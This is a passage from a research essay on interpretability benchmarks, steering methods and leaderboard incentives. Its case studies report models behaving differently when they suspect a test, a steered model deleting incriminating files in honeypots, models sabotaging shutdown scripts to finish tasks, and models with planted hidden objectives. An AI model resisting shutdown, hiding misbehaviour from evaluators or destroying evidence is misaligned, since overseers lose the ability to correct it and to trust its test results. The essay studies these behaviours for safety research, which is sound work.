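The last row shows that using labels does not by itself disqualify a method. A method qualifies if its interpretation adds something beyond what the method learns from the labels.

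### Control tasks

A researcher may also want to use a probe to find out what a model represents. In that case high accuracy is ambiguous, because the probe may have learned the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to tell the difference in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a model's activations. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" always has tag 7 and "run" always has tag 12, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the tags. The tags mean nothing, so the model has no reason to represent them, and a probe can get them right only by memorising which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang then calculate

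selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In their experiments, a linear probe and a more flexible probe with a hidden layer predicted parts of speech with almost equal accuracy. The flexible probe was much better at predicting the random tags, so its accuracy on parts of speech was weaker evidence about the model.

A probe could pass Méloux and colleagues' test, which compares it with probes on random networks, and still fail a control task, which gives the same model a different task. It might beat every probe on a random network because training gave the model better information about words, yet still do most of the classifying itself.

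An engineer who wants a detector has no reason to care about selectivity. If the flexible probe is slightly more accurate, it wins on an accuracy leaderboard, even though the linear probe tells researchers more about the model. People competing on accuracy can therefore let the probe compute more and more of the answer itself. The critics' charge depends on a mechanism like this, and steering research has the best evidence on whether it operates in practice.

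### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to include the concept in its replies. Its sets of 500 concepts come from a public list of descriptions of SAE latents in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples that express it, and the benchmark contrasts these with texts that do not.

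To score steering, a judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), whether it answers the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A reply that repeats "bridge bridge bridge" gets zero however clearly it expresses the concept.

Prompting worked best for steering. The prompting baseline has a language model turn the concept's name into an instruction, which goes before the user's request. Fine-tuning came next, and SAEs and difference in means were far behind. Difference in means steers with the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

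The team also entered its own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from the labelled texts and uses it for both detection and steering. According to *HyperSteer* (2025), the method detects the concept by measuring how far each token's activation points along the direction, and it sets the steering strength from the highest-scoring tokens. ReFT-r1 steered much better than the SAE or difference in means, but not as well as prompting.

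Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. SAE latents matched to concepts by their descriptions had an average AUROC of only 0.695, and picking the latents by labels instead raised this to 0.917. The gain came entirely from the choice of latent, which takes 14 bits to specify, and required no further knowledge of the model. Picking by labels didn't help with steering, where it scored 0.186 on the larger model, compared with 0.191 for picking by description.

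The low detection score is awkward for SAEs because the concepts came from descriptions of their own latents. It fits Huang and colleagues' finding that such descriptions are often wrong about when a unit activates. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concept list for a different reason, arguing that concepts taken from SAEs are often very specific and do not form an organised hierarchy.

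The steering results only partly support the critics. The first winner, prompting, doesn't look inside the model, but it uses no labelled examples of the concept, so it isn't supervised learning on labels. Labels also didn't guarantee success, since difference in means uses them and barely beat the SAE.

### What researchers entered next

Researchers have been trying to beat prompting on AxBench ever since. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains on pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. Adding the learned direction should make the reply with the concept more likely, and removing it should erase the concept. *HyperSteer* trains a second network on many concepts at once to produce a steering vector from a written description. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a method called A-PSR to imitate what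 prompting does to a model's activations. They also collected the scores of earlier methods on two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | What it learns from | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | No examples of the concept | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | Labelled texts | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled texts | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights) | Labelled texts | 0.641 | 0.602 |
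| Prompting | No examples of the concept | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS (version with several directions) | Pairs of replies | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | Labelled texts for many concepts | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | Labelled texts and the prompted model's activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Every method in the table that beat prompting on either model learned from texts that people or models had written to show the concept. The methods also became harder to interpret. ReFT-r1 adds one direction at one layer, and a person could study that direction. A-PSR learns a direction and a rule for its strength at every layer, and HyperSteer stores what it learns in a separate network.

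Two papers defended SAEs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that some latents mostly detect patterns in the input, others mostly affect the output, and few do both. Researchers had been choosing latents by the texts that activate them, so they often steered with the first kind. For example, strengthening a latent that responds to the word "primary" made the model write "school school school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The paper's method for finding latents that affect the output needs no labels. It strengthens each latent during a single run on a neutral prompt and checks whether the words associated with it become more likely.

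The team describes the result as a nearly threefold improvement on AxBench, but much of that did not come from choosing better latents:

| Layer of the 9-billion-parameter model | AxBench's score for SAEs | The team's rerun, all latents | The team's rerun, selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, rerunning the benchmark raised the score by 0.247, while selecting latents raised it by only 0.083. The team thinks different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why its rerun differed from the original. The selected latents also appear to cover fewer concepts than the baselines had to. Still, the distinction between the two kinds of latent is a finding about models, and a task metric helped reveal it.

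In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. However, this procedure selects concepts that the SAE represents well, while AxBench fixes the concepts beforehand. The result is useful to interpretability researchers because it shows that some latents steer well and have correct labels, but someone who needs a particular concept may still not find a latent for it.

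A-PSR is the best example of a winning supervised method that also taught researchers something. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the usual steering methods add the same amount at every token. A-PSR therefore predicts how much to add at each token from that token's activation. In a test on flattery, A-PSR matched the steering prompt's activations in later layers more closely than a paraphrase of that prompt did.

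The same paper shows how pursuing a high score can lead researchers away from this kind of understanding. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, training the method only to produce the right text usually scored higher than training it to match the prompted model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte say that the lack of faithfulness can be an advantage there. A researcher who wanted the highest score would usually have chosen the version that describes prompting less accurately.

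By late 2026, some of the strongest new entries were close to plain fine-tuning. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train small add-ons to the model's attention weights on labelled pairs from many concepts, then test them on concepts outside the training data. Their method scored 1.51 on the smaller Gemma model, while prompting scored 1.05 in the same test. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a "shift adapter" came within 6% of the steering score of an ordinary LoRA trained separately for each concept.

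These numbers come from different runs, so small differences mean little. Prompting got 0.731 in the original benchmark and 1.05 in Jafari and colleagues' version, a gap larger than most of the advances in the table. AxBench's fine-tuning baseline also seems to have been weaker than it could have been. In the scores Heyman and Vandeputte collected, a LoRA trained with RePS got 0.793 on the smaller model, while AxBench's own LoRA got 0.641. Marks's demand for the best available baseline applies here, because a method that beat AxBench's LoRA may not beat a better-trained one.

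### A wider test of the winners

AxBench rates how well a reply expresses the concept, how relevant it is and how fluent it is, but doesn't measure whether steering has made the model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added such measures and compared 23 methods on AxBench's concepts. Four were prompting and fine-tuning baselines. Judging by the paper's descriptions, all of the other 19 except plain SAE steering learned from examples of the concepts.

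None of these 19 methods expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage on the combined measure of side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, but its average loss on the side-effect measures was 0.12 on a normalised scale. Methods that learned from examples by direct optimisation usually had a better trade-off than those that computed a direction.

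Some methods that beat prompting on AxBench stopped doing so once researchers measured more of what users care about, as Goodhart's law predicts. However, the results do not show that competition on AxBench caused these side effects, because side effects generally grew with steering strength for all kinds of methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also compared methods using only concepts on which every method's replies met a minimum standard of fluency and relevance. The ranking stayed the same, but no concepts qualified at the strictest standards.

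Yang and colleagues also included difference in means with randomly shuffled labels. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this shows how high a method can score without any information about the concept.

AxBench is the most direct evidence available on what a task leaderboard rewards, and it mostly supports the critics. Most of the methods that rose in the rankings learned from examples, and some of the later ones are close to fine-tuning. But many people who work on steering set out to control models, not to explain them, so the trend doesn't show that researchers gave up on interpretability to win.

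### Supervision that tests a hypothesis

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's second track, on locating a variable, shows that supervised learning can support an explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model answers multiple-choice questions by finding the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter at that position. The right answer is second in one question and fourth in another. If the researcher has located the part of the activations that carries the position, copying that part from the second question into the first should make the model give the letter of the first question's fourth option. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

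Distributed alignment search did best of the original methods. It uses gradient descent to find a group of directions for which the swaps work, and it is supervised because it learns from the predicted answers. SAE latents did no better than the model's neurons.

This method differs from a probe under the test of shuffled readings, though. The researcher's hypothesis determines the predicted answers, and if the model doesn't represent the position of the answer, a search through simple directions should fail. The supervised step therefore checks a claim about how the model works. The check becomes weaker as the search becomes more flexible, because a powerful enough mapping could produce the right answers by doing the computation itself. The one team that entered this track in the 2025 competition got its gains partly by using non-linear mappings, which need the same kind of control as a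 flexible probe.

### Interpreters that learn from questions and answers

Other researchers have used supervision to train whole models to do the interpreting. An activation oracle is a language model trained on many examples with known answers to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the user seems to be a security engineer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such models could recover information that a model had acquired through fine-tuning and that was not in the prompt, including harmful tendencies, even though the oracles had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. They matched or beat the other methods that use a model's internals on all four of the paper's main tasks.

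This success is hard to describe as fitting labels, because the training examples did not contain answers to these new kinds of questions. An oracle can still give fluent, convincing answers that are wrong, and the person asking may have no way to check them.

Transluce's predictive concept decoders are meant to make the answers easier to check. An encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts what the model will do from that list alone. The pair first trains on large amounts of web text, with the model's own outputs as labels, and then on questions from users. A person can read the list to see which concepts the decoder's answer is based on.

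Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, proposes an approach that he argues combines the strengths of pragmatic and ambitious interpretability research. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simple ones, and that the ambitious approach is very indirect and may be impossible. He suggests finding a task that an AI assistant can do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of an ablation. Researchers would then train the assistant on that task at scale and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve the problem of superposition.

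The proposal turns a task metric into a training objective, so the choice of task matters a great deal. Predicting a model's behaviour is a good choice, since Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to do that. But an assistant might recover the original prompt from the activations and then guess the reply as any good language model would. Comparing it with an assistant that gets only the prompt would show how much it learned from the internals. The short list of concepts is only a partial safeguard, because the encoder and decoder could still develop a private code, as the two networks in Dingeto's small autoencoders did.

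Even if an assistant were perfect, we still wouldn't know how much its users understand. Steinhardt suggests training assistants directly to help a person make correct predictions, with another language model standing in for the person. That would come closer to measuring human understanding, but the second model would be a proxy that the assistant could learn to exploit.

### Known and unknown concepts

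Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that the leaderboards test SAEs on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, someone has already named the concept, and better tools than SAEs exist for this. A probe can use all the information in the activations, and an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more than that. Prompting also works well because developers train models to follow instructions.

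In other tasks, the goal is to find the concept itself. Peng and colleagues' main example uses news headlines and data on how much readers engaged with each one. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, look for latents that help predict engagement, and describe them in words. This produces hypotheses that nobody had to think of beforehand, such as that headlines about protests or headlines phrased as questions get a different response. Another example is tracing which concepts a model represents while it finishes a poem or adds two numbers.

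The headline example uses engagement figures as labels to select which latents to keep, but its output is the written descriptions of those latents. Shuffling the descriptions would make the hypotheses worthless, so their value depends on the interpretation.

The distinction fits the results well, partly because Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. Their paper's case for discovery rests on two successes. A member of the DeepMind team agreed that SAEs can give researchers a useful first look at a model or dataset, but compared them to clustering methods, which often divide data in unhelpful ways. This researcher expected a supervised method to do better as soon as someone had a hypothesis. The researcher was also unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that only examine a model's inputs and outputs, so claims about discovery also need to be tested against baselines.

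A task metric can test discovery if it hides the concept from the method. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) does this with AxBench's concepts. Each method gets only a steering vector and has to describe what it stands for. A judge then tries to use the description to pick the right concept out of ten similar ones. The paper's new method did about as well as a natural language autoencoder and 34 percentage points better than a search through a collection of texts. The vectors were made using labels, but a method has to interpret the vectors correctly to win and can't do so by training on those labels.

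### Problems without the right labels

If interpretability tools are interchangeable with other techniques, as Casper holds, then engineers should use prompting when it steers best, and a benchmark that shows this has served its purpose. This is a good answer for someone who wants to control a model, but such a benchmark can't support claims about understanding, because the best-scoring method may not involve understanding the model.

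Marks instead looks for problems where people can't collect the right data. In the discussion of DeepMind's SAE results, he estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He expected more to come from overseeing a model's thinking when no available data separates good thinking from bad. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks its human supervisors believe. People can collect cases where the two differ, but the supervisors are mistaken in those cases, so they can't label the answers correctly. A classifier trained on their labels would favor the model that reports its supervisors' beliefs.

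He also thinks that a rough understanding of a model's internals should be enough to help with such problems. If it isn't, he doubts that a complete and precise understanding would add much. SHIFT, his method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, was an attempt to show that a rough understanding can help.

Another participant doubted that the problem would come up in practice, since interpretability takes a lot of work that might instead go into creating the missing data. This objection is strong for the pneumonia classifier, because a hospital group can usually obtain more X-rays, even if they are expensive. It is weaker for the model that reports its supervisors' beliefs, because collecting more cases doesn't help people who can't tell which answers are right. Nobody yet knows how often developers will face problems of that kind, or whether they will find another way to check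 the answers.

A leaderboard could still include such problems if its organisers knew the right labels and withheld them from the competitors. The organisers would also have to choose a concept that people can't simply ask the model about, such as a belief that it has learned to hide, because prompting can do well without labels. On AxBench, prompting got no labelled examples and scored nearly five times as high as an SAE latent on the smaller model.

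## Case studies: what was learned when a task was won

Marks and his colleagues built SHIFT for a problem where the labels needed for ordinary training are unavailable. It performed best on its task, but about a year later a much simpler method matched it. Researchers have described this project and a few others in enough detail to show which method solved the task and whether anyone understood the model better afterwards.

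### SHIFT and the deleted words

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the paper that introduced SHIFT, tested it on telling nurses from professors in Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. In the training set every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can get every answer right by learning to recognise gender. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Under the rules of Marks's fair fight, nobody may train on labelled biographies that separate gender from profession.

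The team trained a linear classifier on the activations of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and then followed these steps:

1. Use SAEs to find the latents that most affect the classifier's answers. There were 67.
2. Read the texts that activate each latent and decide whether it has anything to do with profession. The team judged that 55 did not, including some that promote words associated with women.
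3. Switch off those 55 latents.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

The second step relies on a person's understanding of the latents, and the team read them well. Choosing which 55 latents to switch off by reading them gave the same accuracy as choosing them with gender labels.

A 2025 blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, tried two simpler approaches. The first switched off only the ten latents computed from the model's initial representation of each token, before any layer has processed the text, so these latents can respond only to particular words. The second, which used no SAE, deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text.

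| Method | Accuracy on the balanced test | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 latents off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 word-level latents off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents off | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
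| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier handles least well. (The blog post gives the biased classifier's accuracy as 63%.)

Switching off the ten word-level latents produced about 90% of the gain from switching off all 55. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), an earlier paper by Karvonen and colleagues, had found much the same. Switching off only the other 45 worked nearly as well on average, but much worse on the worst group.

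Word deletion ties with SHIFT only if it uses layer 1. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, it was 6.6 points behind SHIFT with further training. Choosing layer 1 because it did best on the balanced test would mean using labels that the rules forbid. Still, Marks accepted that the baseline matches SHIFT under the same rules.

Marks separated two lessons that a test like this can teach. The first is whether a method works as intended. SHIFT could have failed by leaving the classifier enough information about gender to keep using it after latents were switched off, but it didn't. The second is whether the method beats simpler ones, and SHIFT did not. Marks thinks people underrate this second lesson. SHIFT may have succeeded only by doing roughly what word deletion does, which is why he worries about "fancy token deletion". If so, it may also fail on the harder tasks where people are tempted to say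 it would obviously beat word deletion. He regards the results without the word-level latents as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

The baseline arguably taught people more about the classifier than the original win did, because it showed that individual words were probably enough to explain the classifier's reliance on gender. The first paper had not established this. SHIFT still has the advantage that it can reveal an unwanted cue nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the cue first. In this dataset, the cue was easy to suspect.

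The task also became a way of scoring SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human reader with a language model and calculated

score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy).

By this formula, the original SHIFT scores 0.86 without further training. Deleting words and training on the same layer scores 0.79 without any SAE. Karvonen and colleagues offered a faster version that chooses which latents to remove using gender labels instead of a reader's judgment, although SHIFT was meant to work without those labels.

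On a larger Gemma model, the classifier trained on biased biographies of professors and nurses was already 86% accurate on profession and only 64% accurate on gender. The score can distinguish SAEs only if there is a large error to correct, so the team removed latents for profession to make the classifier better at gender. This makes sense for ranking SAEs, but it is the reverse of removing a bias. In May 2025, *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* still presented the biography task as a practical use for its SAEs. SAEBench also includes a version of the score, which appears to be one of the two concept-removal metrics that did badly in Chanin's audit.

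### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its 2025 safety report on that model, describes the work on evaluation awareness that the DeepMind essay presents as an example to follow. Anthropic's researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before a compliance check. It misbehaved in none of them, while the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test, so the score alone could not show whether the model had improved or had just become better at spotting tests.

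The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE latents, including four that had become more active on such tests during training, one of which was labelled "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For instance, the researchers subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model against one direction at a time.

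All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most, and was between 0% and 5% for most directions. Steering against ten random SAE latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not simply a result of disturbing the model.

The widely quoted figure of about 8% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 14 results. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, the highest of the 14 counts, each out of 100 prompts, would still average nearly 8. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the model's answers. The evidence that misbehaviour rose above zero is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much it rose.

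Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, credits the result to subtracting activations on a single pair of prompts and says that ambitious reverse engineering was useless here. The system card's results are more favourable to SAEs. In longer automated audits, the two directions that most clearly raised several kinds of bad behaviour were the SAE latent for "fake or suspicious content" and the vector for fictional versus real scenarios. SAEs were about as good for steering as a method that needs far fewer resources. They were more useful for diagnosis, because the latents that grew more active during training were part of the evidence that the model had become more sensitive to tests.

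The researchers say they do not yet understand the mechanism. Noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, in which case its good behaviour involves no scheming. The directions might also mix awareness of tests with good behaviour, or steering might damage the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses its decisions when it misbehaves. Without steering, the latents only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

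The effect also depended on the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero even with steering.

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if the honeypots had been real, so the steered result can't be checked against the true behavior. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often during evaluations than in deployment, so that the correct result is known. A steering vector made from the model before this training got the trained model to behave in evaluations as it does in deployment.

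Later work weakened the case that steering is needed for this. *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* reports that certain short prompts reduced the same model's type-hint rate to 29%, close to its 26% in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that reveals its awareness through a marker in its output. Telling the model it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker, and steering vectors were less effective.

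Steering's effect on misbehaviour has not carried over reliably to other models either. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that similar steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but had little effect on its rate of misaligned behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness did not increase measured self-preservation in either steered model.

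Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, give one reason why results might differ. Qwen3-32B, an open model, sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its abilities and sometimes that the user was testing its safety. It complied with harmful requests 57% of the time when it suspected an abilities test and 25% when it suspected a safety test. Steering changed how often it reasoned each way, so the same reduction in "awareness" can lead to quite different behaviour. They also cite a replication on a large open model in which unrelated vectors matched the dedicated ones, unlike the random latents in Sonnet.

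Hua also points to a possible cause of the original 0%. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. If that training taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise the tests, the perfect score was partly a Goodhart effect, which steering helped to expose. Part of the improvement still seems real, because Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 even under the most effective steering.

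### DeepMind and the shutdown script

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a fuller explanation of a strange behaviour without looking inside a model. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team recreated this situation for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model must request problems one at a time, then submit all its answers together. On the third request it learns that the next one will shut down the machine, which would stop it from submitting anything.

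The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as complying only if it made the next request immediately. If it looked around the file system first, the episode counted as a failure.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It may be shut down and must allow this | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
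| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

After the second version, the researchers read the model's reasoning before it acted. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. Sometimes it issued no command because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown. The researchers rewrote the instructions to clear up both points, and the model then had no failures in 1,000 episodes, so the true failure rate on that prompt is probably below 0.3%.

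This explanation passed tests that could have refuted it. If the model had been trying to survive, threatening to wipe it should have brought the resistance back, but it didn't. The clarified instructions, which the team had written for Gemini, also produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each.

However, the explanation does not cover every model. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* finds that behaviour depends on how clear the instruction is and where it appears. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own setup and found it less effective than their own wording. They concluded that models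 are too sensitive to wording for this test to reveal much about self-preservation. Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so its behaviour may not show what it would do if the threat were real.

A commenter objected that the finding was still worrying because a model that resists shutdown in order to finish a task is reasoning in just the way safety researchers fear, and clear instructions may only outweigh that reasoning for now. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the results fit a narrow concern with the task at hand and give no extra evidence of a general drive to survive. The experiment can't show how strong this reasoning would become in a more capable model.

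Of all these projects, this one gives the clearest account of why a model did something. It needed no activations, but it depended on the model writing down reasoning that matched its later actions. A contest limited to methods that use model internals would have excluded the approach that worked.

### Search engines and final checks

In the auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and three found it. The fastest was a researcher on a team with SAEs, who took 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which latents were active, and used them to find training documents that revealed the objective. Anthropic's researchers later used the same sentence as a query for a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. One of the revealing documents came 20th, although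 only about one in 10,000 documents in the collection was of that kind. The search never used the audited model, so the SAE's success with that sentence is poor evidence that it had uncovered something the model was hiding. SAEs did better than the search when the starting point was an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate added for no reason. They led to the right documents, and the search did not. The researchers concluded that interpretability could help with audits in principle, but they wanted more blind trials before saying that it does in practice. Anthropic later reported that methods from the game had informed its audits of production models.

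Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet work, mostly leaves tasks until the end. According to the DeepMind essay, the team picks an interesting question or strange behaviour and tries many methods on it, including latents, probes, steering and prefilling the model's responses, until it understands what is happening. It then often finds a task that the insight helps with.

Choosing the task last removes one source of causal Goodhart, because nobody designs the method to raise the score, but some pressure remains. In the Sonnet project, the researchers still tuned the steering to bring out the effect. Researchers can also choose a task that the finding is likely to pass. This easily happens even to careful people, as SHIFT shows. Marks's team compared it with the only reasonable baseline they could think of, and someone outside the team found a stronger one. A final check is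 more convincing when someone with no stake in the finding chooses the baseline.

### Projects that nobody wrote up

Case reports can't show how often task-driven projects produce insight. People usually write about a project because it worked, or because someone has shown that an earlier success was weaker than it looked. Suppose one team starts ten task-driven projects and learns something about a model from three of them. Another team starts forty curiosity-driven projects and also learns something from three. Readers would see three good papers from each team and couldn't tell that the first team's success rate was four times as high.

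The missing projects are especially relevant to the critics' claim that tasks displace mechanistic work. The DeepMind team's two-week rule for exploratory projects must stop some dead ends, but it may also stop projects that would have succeeded in the third month. Without a public list of dropped projects and the reasons for dropping them, neither side can estimate how much useful work the rule prevents.

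Anthropic has reduced this problem for audits with AuditBench, a 2026 set of models with planted secret behaviours. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, so researchers can count the failures as well as the successes. The models also reveal their planted behaviours less readily than many earlier test models. Some of them confessed on more than half of the prompts before extra training against confession, and the best version of that training brought the rate below 2%. But the benchmark only scores whether an investigator finds the planted behaviour, so one who dropped it to follow up something more interesting about the model would count as a failure.

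## Evidence from leaderboards in natural language processing

Interpretability's main public benchmarks are only a few years old, too new to show how years of competition affect a field. Natural language processing (NLP) has organised much of its research around shared tests since the late 1980s. Most of the scores below come from models from 2017 to 2020, which current models far outperform. How those models earned their scores is still relevant, because a method can earn a score on an interpretability benchmark in much the same ways.

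### The common task method

In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, accused research on machine translation and speech recognition of glamour and deceit, and American funding dried up. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) credits Charles Wayne, who managed research programmes for the US government, with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s. Wayne emphasised evaluation, an approach Church calls "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

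The practice that grew out of this is the common task method. Organisers publish training examples, fix a metric, and keep back test examples that competitors never see. Every team submits a system, and the organisers score all the systems on the same hidden examples. The speech researcher John Makhoul traces the method to a 1987 workshop run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in a talk abstract that Church, Liberman and Kordoni (2021) included in *Benchmarking*. The workshop compared a system built on rules with one that learned from data. The choice of metric was contentious, but researchers soon settled on the word error rate:

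word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) / words actually spoken.

If someone says "the judge paid the actor" and the system writes "the judge played actor", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%. Even an official who knows nothing about speech can check this number. A research group with an elegant theory and a high error rate could no longer claim to be ahead.

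The linguist Mark Liberman, in another abstract from the same workshop, credits the method with turning speech recognition and machine translation "from science fiction fantasies to everyday practical fact". He says it allowed decades of small improvements before either technology was commercially viable. Liberman is not a neutral judge, since he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies researchers with shared data. The method's effect is also hard to isolate, because computers became much faster over the same decades and there was no similar field without shared tests for comparison. But his account explains why the method appeals to Marks, who wanted interpretability to have a metric of this kind.

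### What a ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, compared what raises a model's place on a leaderboard with what makes it useful to the people who build language software. They found three differences:

- A small gain in accuracy helps a user, but it earns no credit on a leaderboard unless the model overtakes another one.
- A user pays for a model's size, energy use and slowness, while most leaderboards treat predictions as free.
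- A user benefits from a model that copes with unfamiliar text and treats different groups of people equally well. A leaderboard that scores only average accuracy on its own test data does not reward this.

In their example, a simple word-counting method gets 78% on some task, an older neural network gets 81%, and the best model gets 92%. A small, fast model with 85% would suit many users, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. They acknowledge that people built smaller, faster models anyway, such as DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT and keeps 97% of its language ability, because small size and speed are valuable in themselves. The missing incentive slowed this work but did not stop it. They propose requiring entrants to report measures such as size and speed, so that each user can re-rank the models.

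Interpretability benchmarks are most likely to leave out how well a person can understand a method. AxBench's steering test scores only the text the steered model writes, so ReFT-r1's score doesn't reflect that it is easier to study than HyperSteer.

Anna Rogers, an NLP researcher, argued in a 2019 blog post that large pretrained models had broken the leaderboards. If the winner had far more data and computing power than its rivals, the win doesn't show that its design is better. Eunsol Choi gave an example at the 2021 workshop. Researchers had built benchmarks to test whether systems could combine several facts to answer a question, but the best scores often came from a bigger pretrained model rather than a design for combining facts. Researchers learned little from such wins about which designs reason well.

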